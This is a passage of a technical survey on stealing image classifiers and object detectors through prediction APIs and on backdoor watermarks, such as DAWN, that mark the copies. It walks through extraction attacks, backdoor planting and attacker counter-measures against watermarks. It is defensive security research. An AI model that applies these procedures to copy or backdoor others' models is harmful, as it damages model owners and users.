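# Backdoor watermarks against model extraction through prediction APIs, for classifiers and object detectors

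## How a model is copied through its API and how a backdoor can mark the copy

Many companies offer a trained machine-learning model as an online service. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph of a bird, to the service's prediction API (the interface through which outside programs reach the model) and gets back the name of a species, often with a probability for every species the model was trained to recognize. The model stays on the provider's servers, but anyone who sends in many inputs and saves the answers has a labelled training set and can train a rival model on it. This is called model extraction or model stealing. The model behind the API is the target model, a model trained on its answers is a copy, and a model built without those answers is an independent model.

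Backdoor watermarking lets a provider recognise copies of its model after they are made. The provider causes copies to learn a secret, unusual behaviour that no independent model should have, and later tests suspect models for it. The first such methods protect image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. *Bounding-box Watermarking* (Koda and Morikawa, 2024) extended the idea to object detectors, which find and outline each object in an image.

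### One extraction, step by step

The bird classifier is a real example from *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018). The researchers first acted as the provider and trained the classifier on about 6,000 expert-labelled photographs of 200 bird species. It identified the correct species in 76.5% of test images. They then acted as the attacker, using only what an API would return.

The attacker first collects a set of inputs, called the substitute set. Here the source was ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Only about 1% of the 200 bird species had a category there, so nearly all the pictures showed something else. The attacker draws 60,000 of the photographs at random and sends them to the API. For each image the target model returns 200 probabilities, y₁ to y₂₀₀, one for each species, which add up to one. The attacker stores these probabilities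 with the image, even when it shows something like a sofa and they are meaningless as a bird identification.

The last step is ordinary training. The attacker takes a network that already recognises general images and adjusts its weights to make the cross-entropy loss

L = − Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ

as small as possible over the stored pairs, where ŷₖ is the copy's own probability for species k. For any given answer the loss is lowest when the copy's probabilities equal the target's. At no point does the attacker need anyone who can tell one sparrow from another.

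The copy identified 68.0% of the test birds correctly, or 0.89 of the target's score. When the queries were the target's own training photographs instead, the copy scored 70.3%. In the same set-up, copies of three other classifiers reached 0.96 of the target's accuracy for general objects, 0.89 for indoor scenes and 0.82 for grades of diabetic eye disease. The copy did not need the target's architecture. Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial API that reads facial characteristics from photographs, reaching 0.76 to 0.82 of its accuracy for about $30 in queries.

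### How the attacks developed

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that an attacker can recover some simple models exactly from their answers to queries. Logistic regression, for example, turns an input x of d numbers into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), and the attacker wants to find the d weights w and the offset β. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each answer gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknowns. After d + 1 random queries, the attacker has as many equations as unknowns and can solve for w and β.

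Copying a model that reads handwritten digits from Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Decision trees needed a different method, which searches for the paths through the tree. Copying the larger of two trees on the service BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. In each case the copy agreed with the target on every input tested. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, but they attacked them through the services' commercial interfaces.

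Deep networks have too many weights for this to be practical, so attackers turned to imitation. The attack in Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), *PRADA*, suits an attacker who has only a few natural images. The attacker labels these images through the API, chooses an architecture and training settings (by cross-validation on the labelled images) and trains a first, poor copy. The attacker then uses the copy to compute synthetic inputs, for instance by nudging known images in the direction that most changes the copy's prediction. The target labels these inputs, and the attacker adds them to the training set and trains again, repeating the process until the query budget runs out. On two datasets, this produced copies up to 46 percentage points more accurate than those from earlier attacks. *Knockoff Nets*, from the same year, queried the target with large numbers of ordinary photographs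 instead of synthetic images.

Some later attacks need no images because a second network generates the queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that these attacks need millions of queries, while *Knockoff Nets* needs thousands. Orekondy and colleagues quoted a price of $1–2 per thousand queries for image APIs. At that price, 60,000 queries cost $60–120 and a million cost $1,000–2,000, so a competitor might be able to afford even the attacks that need the most queries.

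The other direction was to use fewer queries. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker a large stock of relevant unlabelled images and MixMatch, a training method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, 250 queries produced a copy with 88.0% accuracy. Plain training on 4,000 queries reached 86.5%, and the target model had 95.8% accuracy. Fewer queries also give the copy fewer chances to pick up a watermark.

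The basic extraction method is still in use. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses *Knockoff Nets* and plain query-collect-train as its two attacks. The range of targets, however, has widened. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe low-cost imitations of the language model GPT-3.5 and reconstructions of the object detectors and path planners in self-driving systems. They add that there is still no adequate theory of how extractable a model is under given constraints, and that providers have little guidance for choosing among the many defences. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, stress that one attack can help another. For example, an attacker can use a good copy to practise recovering the target's private training data.

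### What the attacker knows and wants

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two goals for a copy, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the chance that the copy gives the correct label to an input from the task, and fidelity is the chance that it gives the same label as the target, even when that label is wrong. If the bird classifier regularly mistakes a juvenile gull for a tern, an accurate copy would label the bird a gull, while a faithful copy would also label it a tern.

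A company that wants a cheap substitute for the service cares about accuracy, while fidelity matters more to someone who wants to study the copy to find inputs that fool the original. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that attacks built to find such inputs tend to produce copies with much lower classification accuracy. The watermarking literature is mostly about attackers who want a substitute.

A copy made by training cannot reproduce the original model's answers perfectly. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a clothing classifier with the same data and random seeds, so that the runs differed only because of small irregularities in the graphics processor's calculations. Agreement on test images still reached only 93.7%. A copy will therefore miss some of the watermark that the owner has hidden in the answers, and an ownership test has to allow for this.

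Researchers usually assume that the attacker cannot see the target's weights or training data, but they differ on what else the attacker knows or has. Juuti and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, assume that the attacker has to guess it or start from a large public model. Koda and Morikawa give the attacker images from the target's domain, such as street scenes for a pedestrian detector, while Orekondy and colleagues show that unrelated images can also work.

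An API may return only the most likely label, that label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, all the scores, or the raw numbers (logits) from which the model computes its scores. More detail generally makes copying easier, but it is rarely essential.

Szyller and colleagues add two assumptions that much of this field relies on. The first is that the attacker has no prior expectation about any answer and treats whatever the API returns as true. This is plausible for an attacker who used the API because they lacked labels, but less so for one who has a few thousand labels and can spot-check the answers. The second is that the attacker offers the finished copy to the public through their own API. Szyller and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a competing service hurts the owner most. They compare it to watermarks in films and music, where the owner also needs access to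 the suspect file. However, if a company copies a model and runs it only in-house, none of the tests described here can detect the copy.

### What the defender can do

An attacker's stream of photographs can look much like a legitimate customer's. Koda and Morikawa assume that an API server cannot reliably identify attackers from their queries, and DAWN does not try to. The provider therefore has to apply any alterations to everyone's answers, so legitimate customers also receive some altered ones. The alterations also have to be consistent, because an attacker might send the same image twice, perhaps from two accounts, and different answers would reveal the scheme.

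When a suspicious rival service later appears, the owner can only send inputs and look at the outputs, as any customer can, because the rival will not hand over its weights.

A watermark under these conditions identifies copies and does nothing to prevent copying. Providers do have preventive options.

- They can give coarser answers, but Orekondy and colleagues found that copies trained on bare labels still kept 0.76 to 0.84 of the original performance, and copies trained on scores rounded to two decimals kept 0.99.
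- They can perturb the scores with noise, which does little against an attacker who trains on labels alone unless the noise is strong enough to change the top label, and then customers suffer as well.
- They can monitor queries, as Juuti and colleagues do by raising an alarm when the spread of a client's successive queries departs from a bell curve; this caught every earlier extraction attack without false alarms, though those attacks relied on synthetic inputs and a run of ordinary photographs gives such a monitor much less to notice.

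Omitting scores makes extraction harder, but a determined competitor can still do it. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times more queries when they worked from labels only. Some providers also forbid extraction by contract. Koda and Morikawa cite OpenAI's terms, which bar customers from training competing models on API responses. Such a contract is only useful to a provider who can show a breach, which is what a watermark is supposed to make possible.

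### From backdoor attack to ownership mark

Backdoors began as an attack. For example, someone training a classifier of traffic signs could add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square stuck on them to the training data, each labelled "speed limit". The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit sign. The square is the trigger, and the learned response to it is the backdoor. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and defines a backdoored model as one that gives the same output as a clean model on every ordinary input, and an output of the attacker's choosing on every input that carries the trigger.

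Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated such backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and then of street signs. They worried about companies that outsource training and get back a backdoored model that passes all their tests. Planting a backdoor can require very few altered images. Li and colleagues describe a face-recognition attack that needed five in a training set of 600,000 when the trigger was one particular face, and about 50 when it was a pattern such as a pair of glasses.

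The properties that make a backdoor troublesome in an attack also make it useful as a watermark. It is hard to find without knowing the trigger, it lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly, and another model is unlikely to show it by accident. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used backdoors this way in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. The owner trains the model on its normal data plus a secret set of trigger inputs with deliberately wrong labels. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the secret inputs and measures the share for which it returns those wrong labels, called the watermark success rate. An independent model should almost never give those answers. Zhang, Gu and colleagues proposed watermarking for the same purpose that year, in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*.

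Both schemes suit a theft in which someone takes the model file itself, because the backdoor is in the weights. They are poorly suited to extraction, in which the thief trains a new network from queries the thief chooses. Those queries will almost certainly not include the owner's secret inputs, so the copy has no direct chance to learn the odd labels. Szyller and colleagues raise this objection to the earlier schemes.

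There are two ways around this problem. In the first, response marking (called response poisoning in many papers), the provider leaves the target model unchanged and alters a few of the API's answers before returning them. A thief who trains a model on those answers also trains the backdoor into it. DAWN alters fewer than 0.5% of a client's answers. The provider has to build the mark from the queries the client sends, and every customer occasionally gets a wrong answer. Attackers who send few queries are a problem for this method, because 0.5% of 250 queries is about one altered answer.

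In model marking (model poisoning), the provider trains the backdoor into the target model and serves its answers unaltered, so the mark has to reach the copy through answers to ordinary inputs. Designers therefore try to tie the secret behaviour to the normal one. "Entangled watermarks", for example, make the model represent watermark and ordinary inputs in the same way. Wang and Luan report a 2025 result in which putting a backdoor into a model made later extraction less effective. That would help protect the model, but it also suggests that the mark and the model's skill may not pass to a copy independently of each other.

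Koda and Morikawa chose response marking for object detectors.

### What an object detector returns, and how to score it

A classifier returns one label or one list of scores for each image, while a detector returns an entry for every object it finds. Koda and Morikawa write each object as a category c and a bounding box (a, b, w, h), where (a, b) is the centre of the box and w and h are its width and height. For a street scene, a detector might return "car, centre (320, 200), 100 wide, 50 high" and "person, centre (90, 210), 30 wide, 80 high". An attacker can extract a detector the same way as a classifier, by sending it images, storing the returned boxes and categories, and training a new detector on them as if they were human annotations.

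Two boxes are hardly ever identical, so researchers measure how well they match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 5, share 50 units of area and cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33. If a box is stretched by 5% in width and height around the same centre, a change most people would not notice, its IoU with the original is 1/(1.05 × 1.05), or about 0.91.

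The usual score for a detector as a whole is mAP50. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right category and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. To compute average precision, one ranks the predictions by the detector's confidence and averages the precision (the share correct so far) at each true object found. If a picture has two cars and the detector's three guesses, in that order, are right, wrong and right, precision is 1 at the first car and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. mAP50 is the mean of the average precision over all categories. Stretching an accurate box by 5% leaves its IoU well above 0.5, so mAP50 barely changes.

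AUROC measures the ownership test, not the detector. It is the probability that a randomly chosen copy gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen independent model, so guessing would give 50%. Koda and Morikawa train 30 copies and 30 independent models for each setting, which makes 900 pairs. An AUROC of 90% means that the copy scores higher in 810 of them.

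## Analysis of when a watermark survives copying and when a match is chance

An ownership test can go wrong in two ways. The owner may miss a copy that never picked up the watermark, or accuse the wrong company because its independent model gave enough of the secret answers by chance. Researchers have developed some theory for both problems, mostly for models much simpler than the ones companies sell.

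### Why an ordinary backdoor disappears from a copy

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The model receives two random numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, and should answer 1 if their sum is more than 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner adds a backdoor so that the model should also answer 1 whenever x₂ = −1, whatever x₁ is. Ordinary inputs never have this value of x₂.

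The marked model computes

y = σ(R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1)

Each R is one neuron, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The function σ turns the total score into a probability, and the model outputs 1 when the score is positive. For an ordinary input, the score is x₁ + 2x₂ − (x₂ + 2) + 1 = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the correct rule. When x₂ = −1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the third outputs 1, so the score is x₁, which is positive. The model therefore outputs 1, and the backdoor works.

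An attacker now sends ordinary inputs and trains the same kind of network on the answers. Jia and colleagues give the resulting copy as

y = σ(0.96R(x₁) + 0.54R(x₂) + 0.54R(x₂) − 1)

On ordinary inputs the copy's score is 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1, so it follows the original rule closely. When x₂ = −1, both x₂ neurons output 0 and the score is 0.96x₁ − 1, which is at most −0.04. The copy therefore outputs 0 for every x₁, and the watermark does not survive.

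The attacker could learn only the sum of the two weights on x₂ from the ordinary answers, which is 1 in the target and 1.08 in the copy. The backdoor depended on how the target divided that sum between two neurons (2 and −1), which ordinary queries don't reveal. The third neuron contributed to every ordinary prediction, so a watermark can share neurons with the ordinary task and still be lost in copying.

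To see what training does in practice, Jia and colleagues then trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Marked digits had a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner and a changed label. Recording how often each neuron fired showed that marked digits activated different neurons from ordinary digits. They also activated fewer neurons, probably because a white square is easier to recognise than a digit. A deeper network gave the same result. An attacker who sends only ordinary digits therefore learns little about the part of the network that handles the watermark.

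More recent experiments fit this account. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) used synthetic patterns unlike any ordinary input as triggers. They watermarked conventional neural networks and hyperdimensional classifiers, which store one long vector per class and choose the class whose vector is most similar to the input's. Copies trained on the targets' labels for ordinary inputs reproduced much of the targets' behaviour, but the watermark did not remain verifiable in any family of models.

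### Entanglement as a measure of survival

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, proved a condition under which a watermark does not survive copying in linear models, which multiply the input by a matrix to get the output. The attacker sends queries, collects the outputs and solves for the matrix. If every output the attacker sees is orthogonal (at right angles) to every output the target gives on watermark inputs, the attacker's matrix cannot reproduce the watermark outputs.

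The proof uses the usual least-squares solution, for which the copy's output on any input is a weighted sum of outputs the attacker has already seen. If those outputs are all orthogonal to y, no weighted sum of them can equal y. For example, suppose the target returns its two input numbers unchanged, and the attacker sends only (1, 0) and (2, 0). The copy learns to return the first number unchanged and replace the second with zero. On the watermark input (0, 1), the target returns (0, 1) and the copy returns (0, 0).

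The theorem covers only exact orthogonality and exact reproduction, whereas an ownership test usually requires only the top label to match. The vectors (3, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −3) are orthogonal, but the first entry is the largest in both, so a copy could fail in the theorem's sense and still pass the owner's test. The theorem also does not describe what happens when the overlap is partial, which is the usual case.

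For deep networks, Xiao and colleagues define entanglement with the cosine similarity between representations, a representation being the list of numbers that a layer produces for an input. In their experiments they average the representations of the watermark inputs at each layer l to get a vector aₗ, do the same with ordinary inputs to get bₗ, and compute

E = minₗ |aₗ · bₗ| / (‖aₗ‖ ‖bₗ‖)

A value of 0 means the two averages are orthogonal at some layer, and 1 means they point along the same line at every layer. If three layers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the entanglement is the lowest score, 0.2, because one orthogonal layer should be enough to block the watermark. Xiao and colleagues argue this by analogy with the linear case and do not prove it for deep networks.

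They tested the measure on three watermarks and four backdoor attacks. Watermark success in the copies rose with entanglement and fell sharply once entanglement was below 0.3. The kind of trigger mattered less, and even a plain sticker reached the copy when its entanglement was high enough. The exceptions include variants of their own class-feature watermark, which uses a whole invented class of inputs. One variant with entanglement of 0.85 had a success rate of 73% in the copy, and another with 0.04 had 69%. Low entanglement seems to be a sign that a backdoor of the usual kind may not survive copying, but it seems to be a poor predictor for other designs.

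A second theorem connects entanglement to removal. For each input x, let φ(x) list how much the model's output changes when each weight changes slightly. With N_w watermark inputs and N ordinary ones, Xiao and colleagues derive

‖φ(X_w) φ(X)ᵀ‖ ≥ N_w · N · E

The left side measures how strongly the two sets of inputs depend on the same weights. When it is large, an attacker who adjusts the weights to erase the watermark tends to damage ordinary predictions too.

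The derivation applies to a multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of fully connected layers) with one output. It also relies on neural tangent kernel theory, which treats a network in training as a linear function of its weights, an approximation that works best for very wide networks. The proof also seems incomplete where it treats the product of backward signals from two different inputs as positive semidefinite, which is generally true only when an input is paired with itself. The inference from a large left side to actual resistance rests on a correlation in earlier work. The derivation therefore doesn't prove that an entangled watermark in a real image classifier will resist removal, and Xiao and colleagues themselves built an attack that removes highly entangled ones.

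In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) worked out a condition under which a mark must survive copying. Their mark is a secret 64-bit message written into the target's scores and internal features, not a backdoor. The owner reads each bit from the sign of a number computed from the outputs. For example, if that number is 0.30 in the target and differs by at most 0.20 in the copy, its sign cannot flip, so the bit survives.

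In copies trained to match the target's features, this kind of bound guaranteed 50 to 60 of the 64 bits. In copies trained to match its scores, it guaranteed none, but the owner could still detect the message in all of them, so marks can survive even when the bound guarantees nothing. The owner has to measure the copy's error on the inputs used for the test, because a small error on the attacker's training inputs doesn't guarantee a small error on those. The condition can therefore explain why a mark survived, but the owner can't use it to guarantee in advance that one will. In the experiments, a copy inherited a mark only through the kind of output it was trained to match. Message detection stayed at chance when the mark was in the features and the copy had learned from the scores, or the reverse.

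*Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (2024) has the owner select trigger inputs on which proxy models from a given set all agree with the original. This gives a probabilistic guarantee that any other model from that set will also agree, but whether a thief's newly trained copy belongs to the set is an open question.

### How much information a label can carry

An owner who sees only labels gets very little information from each query. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

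The analysis first shows that if trigger inputs never overlap with ordinary inputs, some internal representation keeps all the information useful for the task and none about the watermark labels. A copy could therefore lose the watermark without becoming less accurate. This proves only that such a representation exists, not that training will find it.

Owners can avoid this by choosing triggers that resemble ordinary inputs, such as rotated photographs, but then the two jobs compete for the same label. With C classes, Hu and colleagues prove that

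I(answer; watermark label | true class) ≤ log C − I(answer; true class)

provided the watermark label is independent of the true class. With ten equally common classes, a label carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the answer always reveals the true class, it uses all 3.3 bits and has no room for a watermark. A backdoor makes room by giving wrong answers on its triggers. The formula does not determine how far those errors spread to ordinary inputs, since that depends on how well the network can tell the two apart.

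Hu and colleagues found a trade-off between the target model's accuracy and the watermark's survival in a copy. They tested it on the ten-class benchmark CIFAR-10, using 250 rotated pictures from one class as triggers. When they gave every trigger the same wrong label, the target's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 82.5%, and a copy trained on its outputs still gave the secret label 46.5% of the time. When they gave each trigger its own random label, accuracy fell only to 91.6%, but the copy gave the secret labels just 13.1% of the time, close to the 9.2% of an unmarked model.

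TOPMark uses the scores as well as the label. It sets aside the model's main prediction and uses a secret key to split the other classes into two groups. The owner trains the model to give a chosen group the higher average probability on each trigger, so each trigger encodes one bit. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 94.6% and the test detected all 20 copies, with a threshold that allows at most one false alarm among 20 unmarked models. The test worked with about three scores per answer.

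*FBI* (2022) likewise finds that richer outputs make a model easier to identify, in its case from fewer than ten ordinary inputs chosen one after another. But a thief decides what their own API returns, and if they return only labels, the owner gets only the 3.3 bits.

### How many matches rule out luck

Szyller and colleagues calculate the chance of a false alarm with the binomial distribution. Suppose an independent model has probability p of giving the owner's chosen answer on any one secret input, and that the inputs are independent of each other. The probability of matches on j particular inputs and on none of the other n − j is pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(n, j) ways to choose which j inputs match, so the probability of at least k matches is

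P = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Szyller and colleagues set p, the probability of a chance match on one input, to 1/m for a model with m classes. With 10 classes, 10 secret inputs and a rule that at least 5 must match, the probability of a false alarm is about 0.0016, or one in roughly 610 tests. Exactly five matches have probability 252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.00149, six matches add 0.00014, and the remaining terms add almost nothing.

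A watermark with more inputs is much less likely to match by chance, even if the owner still requires only half of them to match. But a provider that registers a separate watermark for every customer, as DAWN does, has many opportunities to find a match. The probability that at least one watermark matches by chance is at most the probability for a single watermark times the number of watermarks.

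| Secret inputs | Matches required | One watermark | 1,000 watermarks | 1 million watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.0016 | no useful bound | no useful bound |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0000072 | 0.0072 | no useful bound |
| 50 | 25 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Some cells have no useful bound because the multiplication gives a number above 1. Szyller and colleagues aim for a false-alarm probability below 2⁻⁶⁴ (about 5 × 10⁻²⁰) across a million customers, so the probability for each watermark must be below 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶. If half the answers may be wrong, this takes 109 secret inputs for 10 classes, 47 for 43 classes and 27 for 256 classes. Fewer inputs are needed with more classes because a chance match is less likely. With 256 classes and 70 inputs, a single watermark can meet the 2⁻⁶⁴ target even if 80% of the answers are wrong.

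### When independent models match more often than chance

These tiny probabilities depend on p = 1/m, which Szyller and colleagues adopt "for simplicity". *DeepTracer* (2025) uses the same value in its false-claim bound. But an independent model's predictions are not random. If the secret input is an ordinary photograph of a cat with the label "dog", a model with 95% accuracy will usually predict "cat". If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will predict "dog" about 0.6% of the time, so the bound is far too cautious.

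An independent model can also match a watermark by accident. DAWN changes the target's answer by shuffling the classes that the target scored highest. If the target was wrong, the changed answer may be correct, and a good independent model will match it. Triggers can cause similar false matches. Jia and colleagues give the example of a horizontal line near the top of a handwritten "1", which makes it look like a "7". If "7" is the secret label, independent models will predict it too. Their method places the trigger to avoid this, and they report that unmarked models often matched much less than chance.

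For the same method, however, Xiao and colleagues found that unmarked models gave the secret answer 17.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. For three other methods, the rates were 10.0%, 1.5% and 1.0%. Using 17.5% instead of 10% in the binomial formula raises the false-alarm probability for 5 matches out of 10 from 0.0016 to 0.019. For 25 out of 50, it rises from one in a trillion to about 1.6 in ten million, a more than 150,000-fold increase. *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) points out that proof of ownership is inconclusive if unmarked models match often.

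The assumption that matches on different secret inputs are independent is also weak, because many schemes put the same trigger on every secret input and use one secret label throughout. An innocent model might assign every input with the trigger, such as a white square, to the same class. If that class is the secret label, the model matches on all the secret inputs. With ten classes and a randomly chosen secret label, this has probability 0.1, and testing more inputs does not reduce it.

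Poursiami and colleagues avoid both problems with random labels. Before training, the owner uses a secret key to draw a label for each trigger independently, with each of the C classes equally likely. An unrelated model's prediction matches the drawn label with probability exactly 1/C, however biased the model is, because the randomness comes from the key. Karim and colleagues use the same idea with secret bits, each of which an unrelated model matches with probability one half.

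The test's false alarm rates were close to the predicted rates when Poursiami and colleagues ran 36,000 trials per dataset with unrelated keys and 50 triggers. For ten classes, a threshold of 11 matches should give false alarms in 0.935% of trials, and the observed rates on two datasets were 0.925% and 0.966%. A threshold of 14 should give 0.029%, and the observed rates were 0.014% and 0.042%.

However, watermarks with random labels, which have the most reliable statistics, may also be among the easiest to lose, because random labels may be hard for a copy to learn. They nearly vanished from the copies in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and Poursiami and colleagues' watermarks did not survive extraction either.

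An owner can instead estimate the false-alarm rate by training and testing independent models, as Hu and colleagues do. This needs no assumption about p, but a small sample cannot show that the rate is very low. If none of 20 independent models passes the test, the actual rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence.

### Which learning tasks allow a watermark

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, asked when a backdoor watermark can exist at all. They study tasks with yes-or-no labels and measure each party's resources by the size of the circuit it can run, which is roughly its computing budget. For a small error rate ε, they define three things:

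- A watermark is a model with error at most ε, together with secret queries that look like ordinary inputs. Someone with the owner's resources can train from scratch and answer the queries with error at most 2ε. An opponent with a smaller budget who starts from the owner's model gets more than 2ε of them wrong.
- An adversarial defence is a model with error at most ε that can also raise an alarm. It accepts ordinary inputs, and against any attacker within a set budget it either raises the alarm or gets at most 7ε of the queries wrong.
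- A transferable attack is a way to make queries that look ordinary and cause more than 2ε errors in every model that an opponent within a set budget can build.

Their main theorem is that every learnable task has at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. The guarantee holds for problem sizes that recur with a certain frequency, not for every large size. The proof sets up a game between an owner who makes watermarks and an opponent who tries to answer the secret queries correctly or detect them. Such a game always has an equilibrium. If the opponent does well enough at equilibrium, its strategy can serve as an adversarial defence. The defender trains a model, runs the strategy on incoming queries, and raises an alarm if the strategy flags them or if its answers differ too often from the model's. If the owner does well, the queries are hard either for opponents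 who start from the owner's model, which gives a watermark, or for everyone, which gives a transferable attack.

The same task can allow more than one of the three (a watermark, a defence and a transferable attack). When the possible rules are simple enough to have a bounded VC dimension (the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way), a defence exists against attackers with unlimited computing power, so transferable attacks are impossible. Some of these tasks also allow a watermark. Transferable attacks need harder tasks, and the paper's example uses encryption to hide from the defender that a query lies close to the boundary between yes and no.

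Unlike in the ownership tests above, the opponent in these definitions receives the whole model instead of querying an API, and the owner looks for an unusual number of wrong answers instead of particular secret labels. If learning the task takes resources S, the theorem's watermark works only against opponents with less than about √S, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor (around a million for S = 10¹²). This limit can never reach the owner's own resources, because the definition requires that someone with those resources can train a model from scratch and answer correctly. A thief who extracts a model through its API normally trains a complete new network, which takes resources closer to S than to √S, so the guarantee does not cover model extraction.

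## Experiments with watermarks placed in the API's answers

Szyller and colleagues introduced response marking with DAWN (Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks). Later researchers extended the idea to backdoors with a more general trigger and to services that generate text.

### How DAWN picks the queries and the wrong answers

DAWN sits between the target model and its API. For each query, it determines whether to alter the answer and, if so, which wrong answer to return. Both choices should look random to the client but stay the same for a given input, no matter who sends it. DAWN therefore derives them from a keyed hash, a function that maps an input and a secret key to a string of bits that nobody can predict without the key.

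The hash produces 256 bits. DAWN reads the first 128 as a whole number h between 0 and 2¹²⁸ − 1, and alters the answer if

h < r × 2¹²⁸

where r is the fraction of queries that the provider wants to mark. The hash spreads inputs evenly over the whole range, so a new input meets this condition with probability r.

The other 128 bits are the key for a shuffle of the model's scores. If the model gives cat 0.90, dog 0.07 and fox 0.03, the altered answer might be dog 0.90, fox 0.07 and cat 0.03. The wrong answer has the same confidence score as the right one would have had. The shuffle includes only the highest scores, since most of the others are close to zero. Each input has its own shuffle, so an attacker who discovers a few altered answers can't work out a rule for undoing the rest.

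An ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so an attacker could send several slightly noisy versions of each photograph and discard any photograph whose answers disagree, since it is probably marked. To prevent this, DAWN can hash a coarse description of the image instead. It takes the numbers from a middle layer of the target model and records only whether each one is above or below its median on the training images. Szyller and colleagues tested this with ten noisy versions of each of 10,000 handwritten digits. For marked digits, the description and the model's own prediction both stayed the same in more than 85% of cases at four of the five noise levels, and in 74% at the strongest. They did not use this step in their main experiments.

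The hash doesn't depend on the client. But clients send different inputs, so each one receives a different set of altered answers, which the provider records by account. If a suspect model repeats the wrong answers recorded for one account, the provider learns that the model is a copy and which account's queries were used to train it.

### Results against two extraction attacks

The binomial calculation described earlier gives the number of marked inputs for a service with a million clients. The fraction r is this number divided by the number of queries an attacker needs for a useful copy. (Szyller and colleagues invert the fraction in their text, but their figures follow the correct version.) For the digit classifier, r is 109/25,600, or 0.426%.

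They attacked three small networks with the synthetic queries of Juuti and colleagues, and three large ones with ImageNet photographs, as in *Knockoff Nets*.

| Target model | Queries | Marked inputs | Share marked | Target accuracy | Copy accuracy without DAWN | Copy accuracy with DAWN | Watermark success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 25,600 | 109 | 0.426% | 98.7% | 95.0% | 78.9% | 100% |
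| Traffic signs, small | 25,520 | 47 | 0.184% | 91.5% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 160,000 | 109 | 0.068% | 84.5% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| Traffic signs, large | 100,000 | 47 | 0.047% | 98.4% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 100,000 | 109 | 0.109% | 94.7% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
| 256 object classes, large | 100,000 | 27 | 0.027% | 74.6% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 93.5% |

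The test required a success rate above 50%, and it detected all six copies. The paper reports a success rate of 100% for the large traffic-sign copy here but 72.5% in two other tables, both above the threshold. Except for the digit classifier, the copies were about as accurate as they would have been without DAWN, so an attacker would have had little reason to suspect a watermark.

These rates are high because neural networks can memorise individual exceptions, and the owner tests the copy on the same inputs it trained on. The marked inputs are hard to pick out because they are ordinary pictures with nothing in common. Szyller and colleagues tried to find them with a published method that groups training inputs by how strongly they activate a trained network's last hidden layer. An attacker who discarded the inputs it flagged would have lost, on average, 26% of the correctly labelled data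 and 27% of the marked inputs, which is no better than discarding at random.

### What an attacker can do before and during training

A copy may fail to memorise exceptions if the attacker trains it in a way that discourages memorising. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) raises this objection for services that recommend products, arguing that memorised marks are statistical outliers that copying can drop. Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN against two standard techniques, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and weight decay (penalising large weights). They gave the attacker the complete original training set with correct labels, except for 250 marked inputs.

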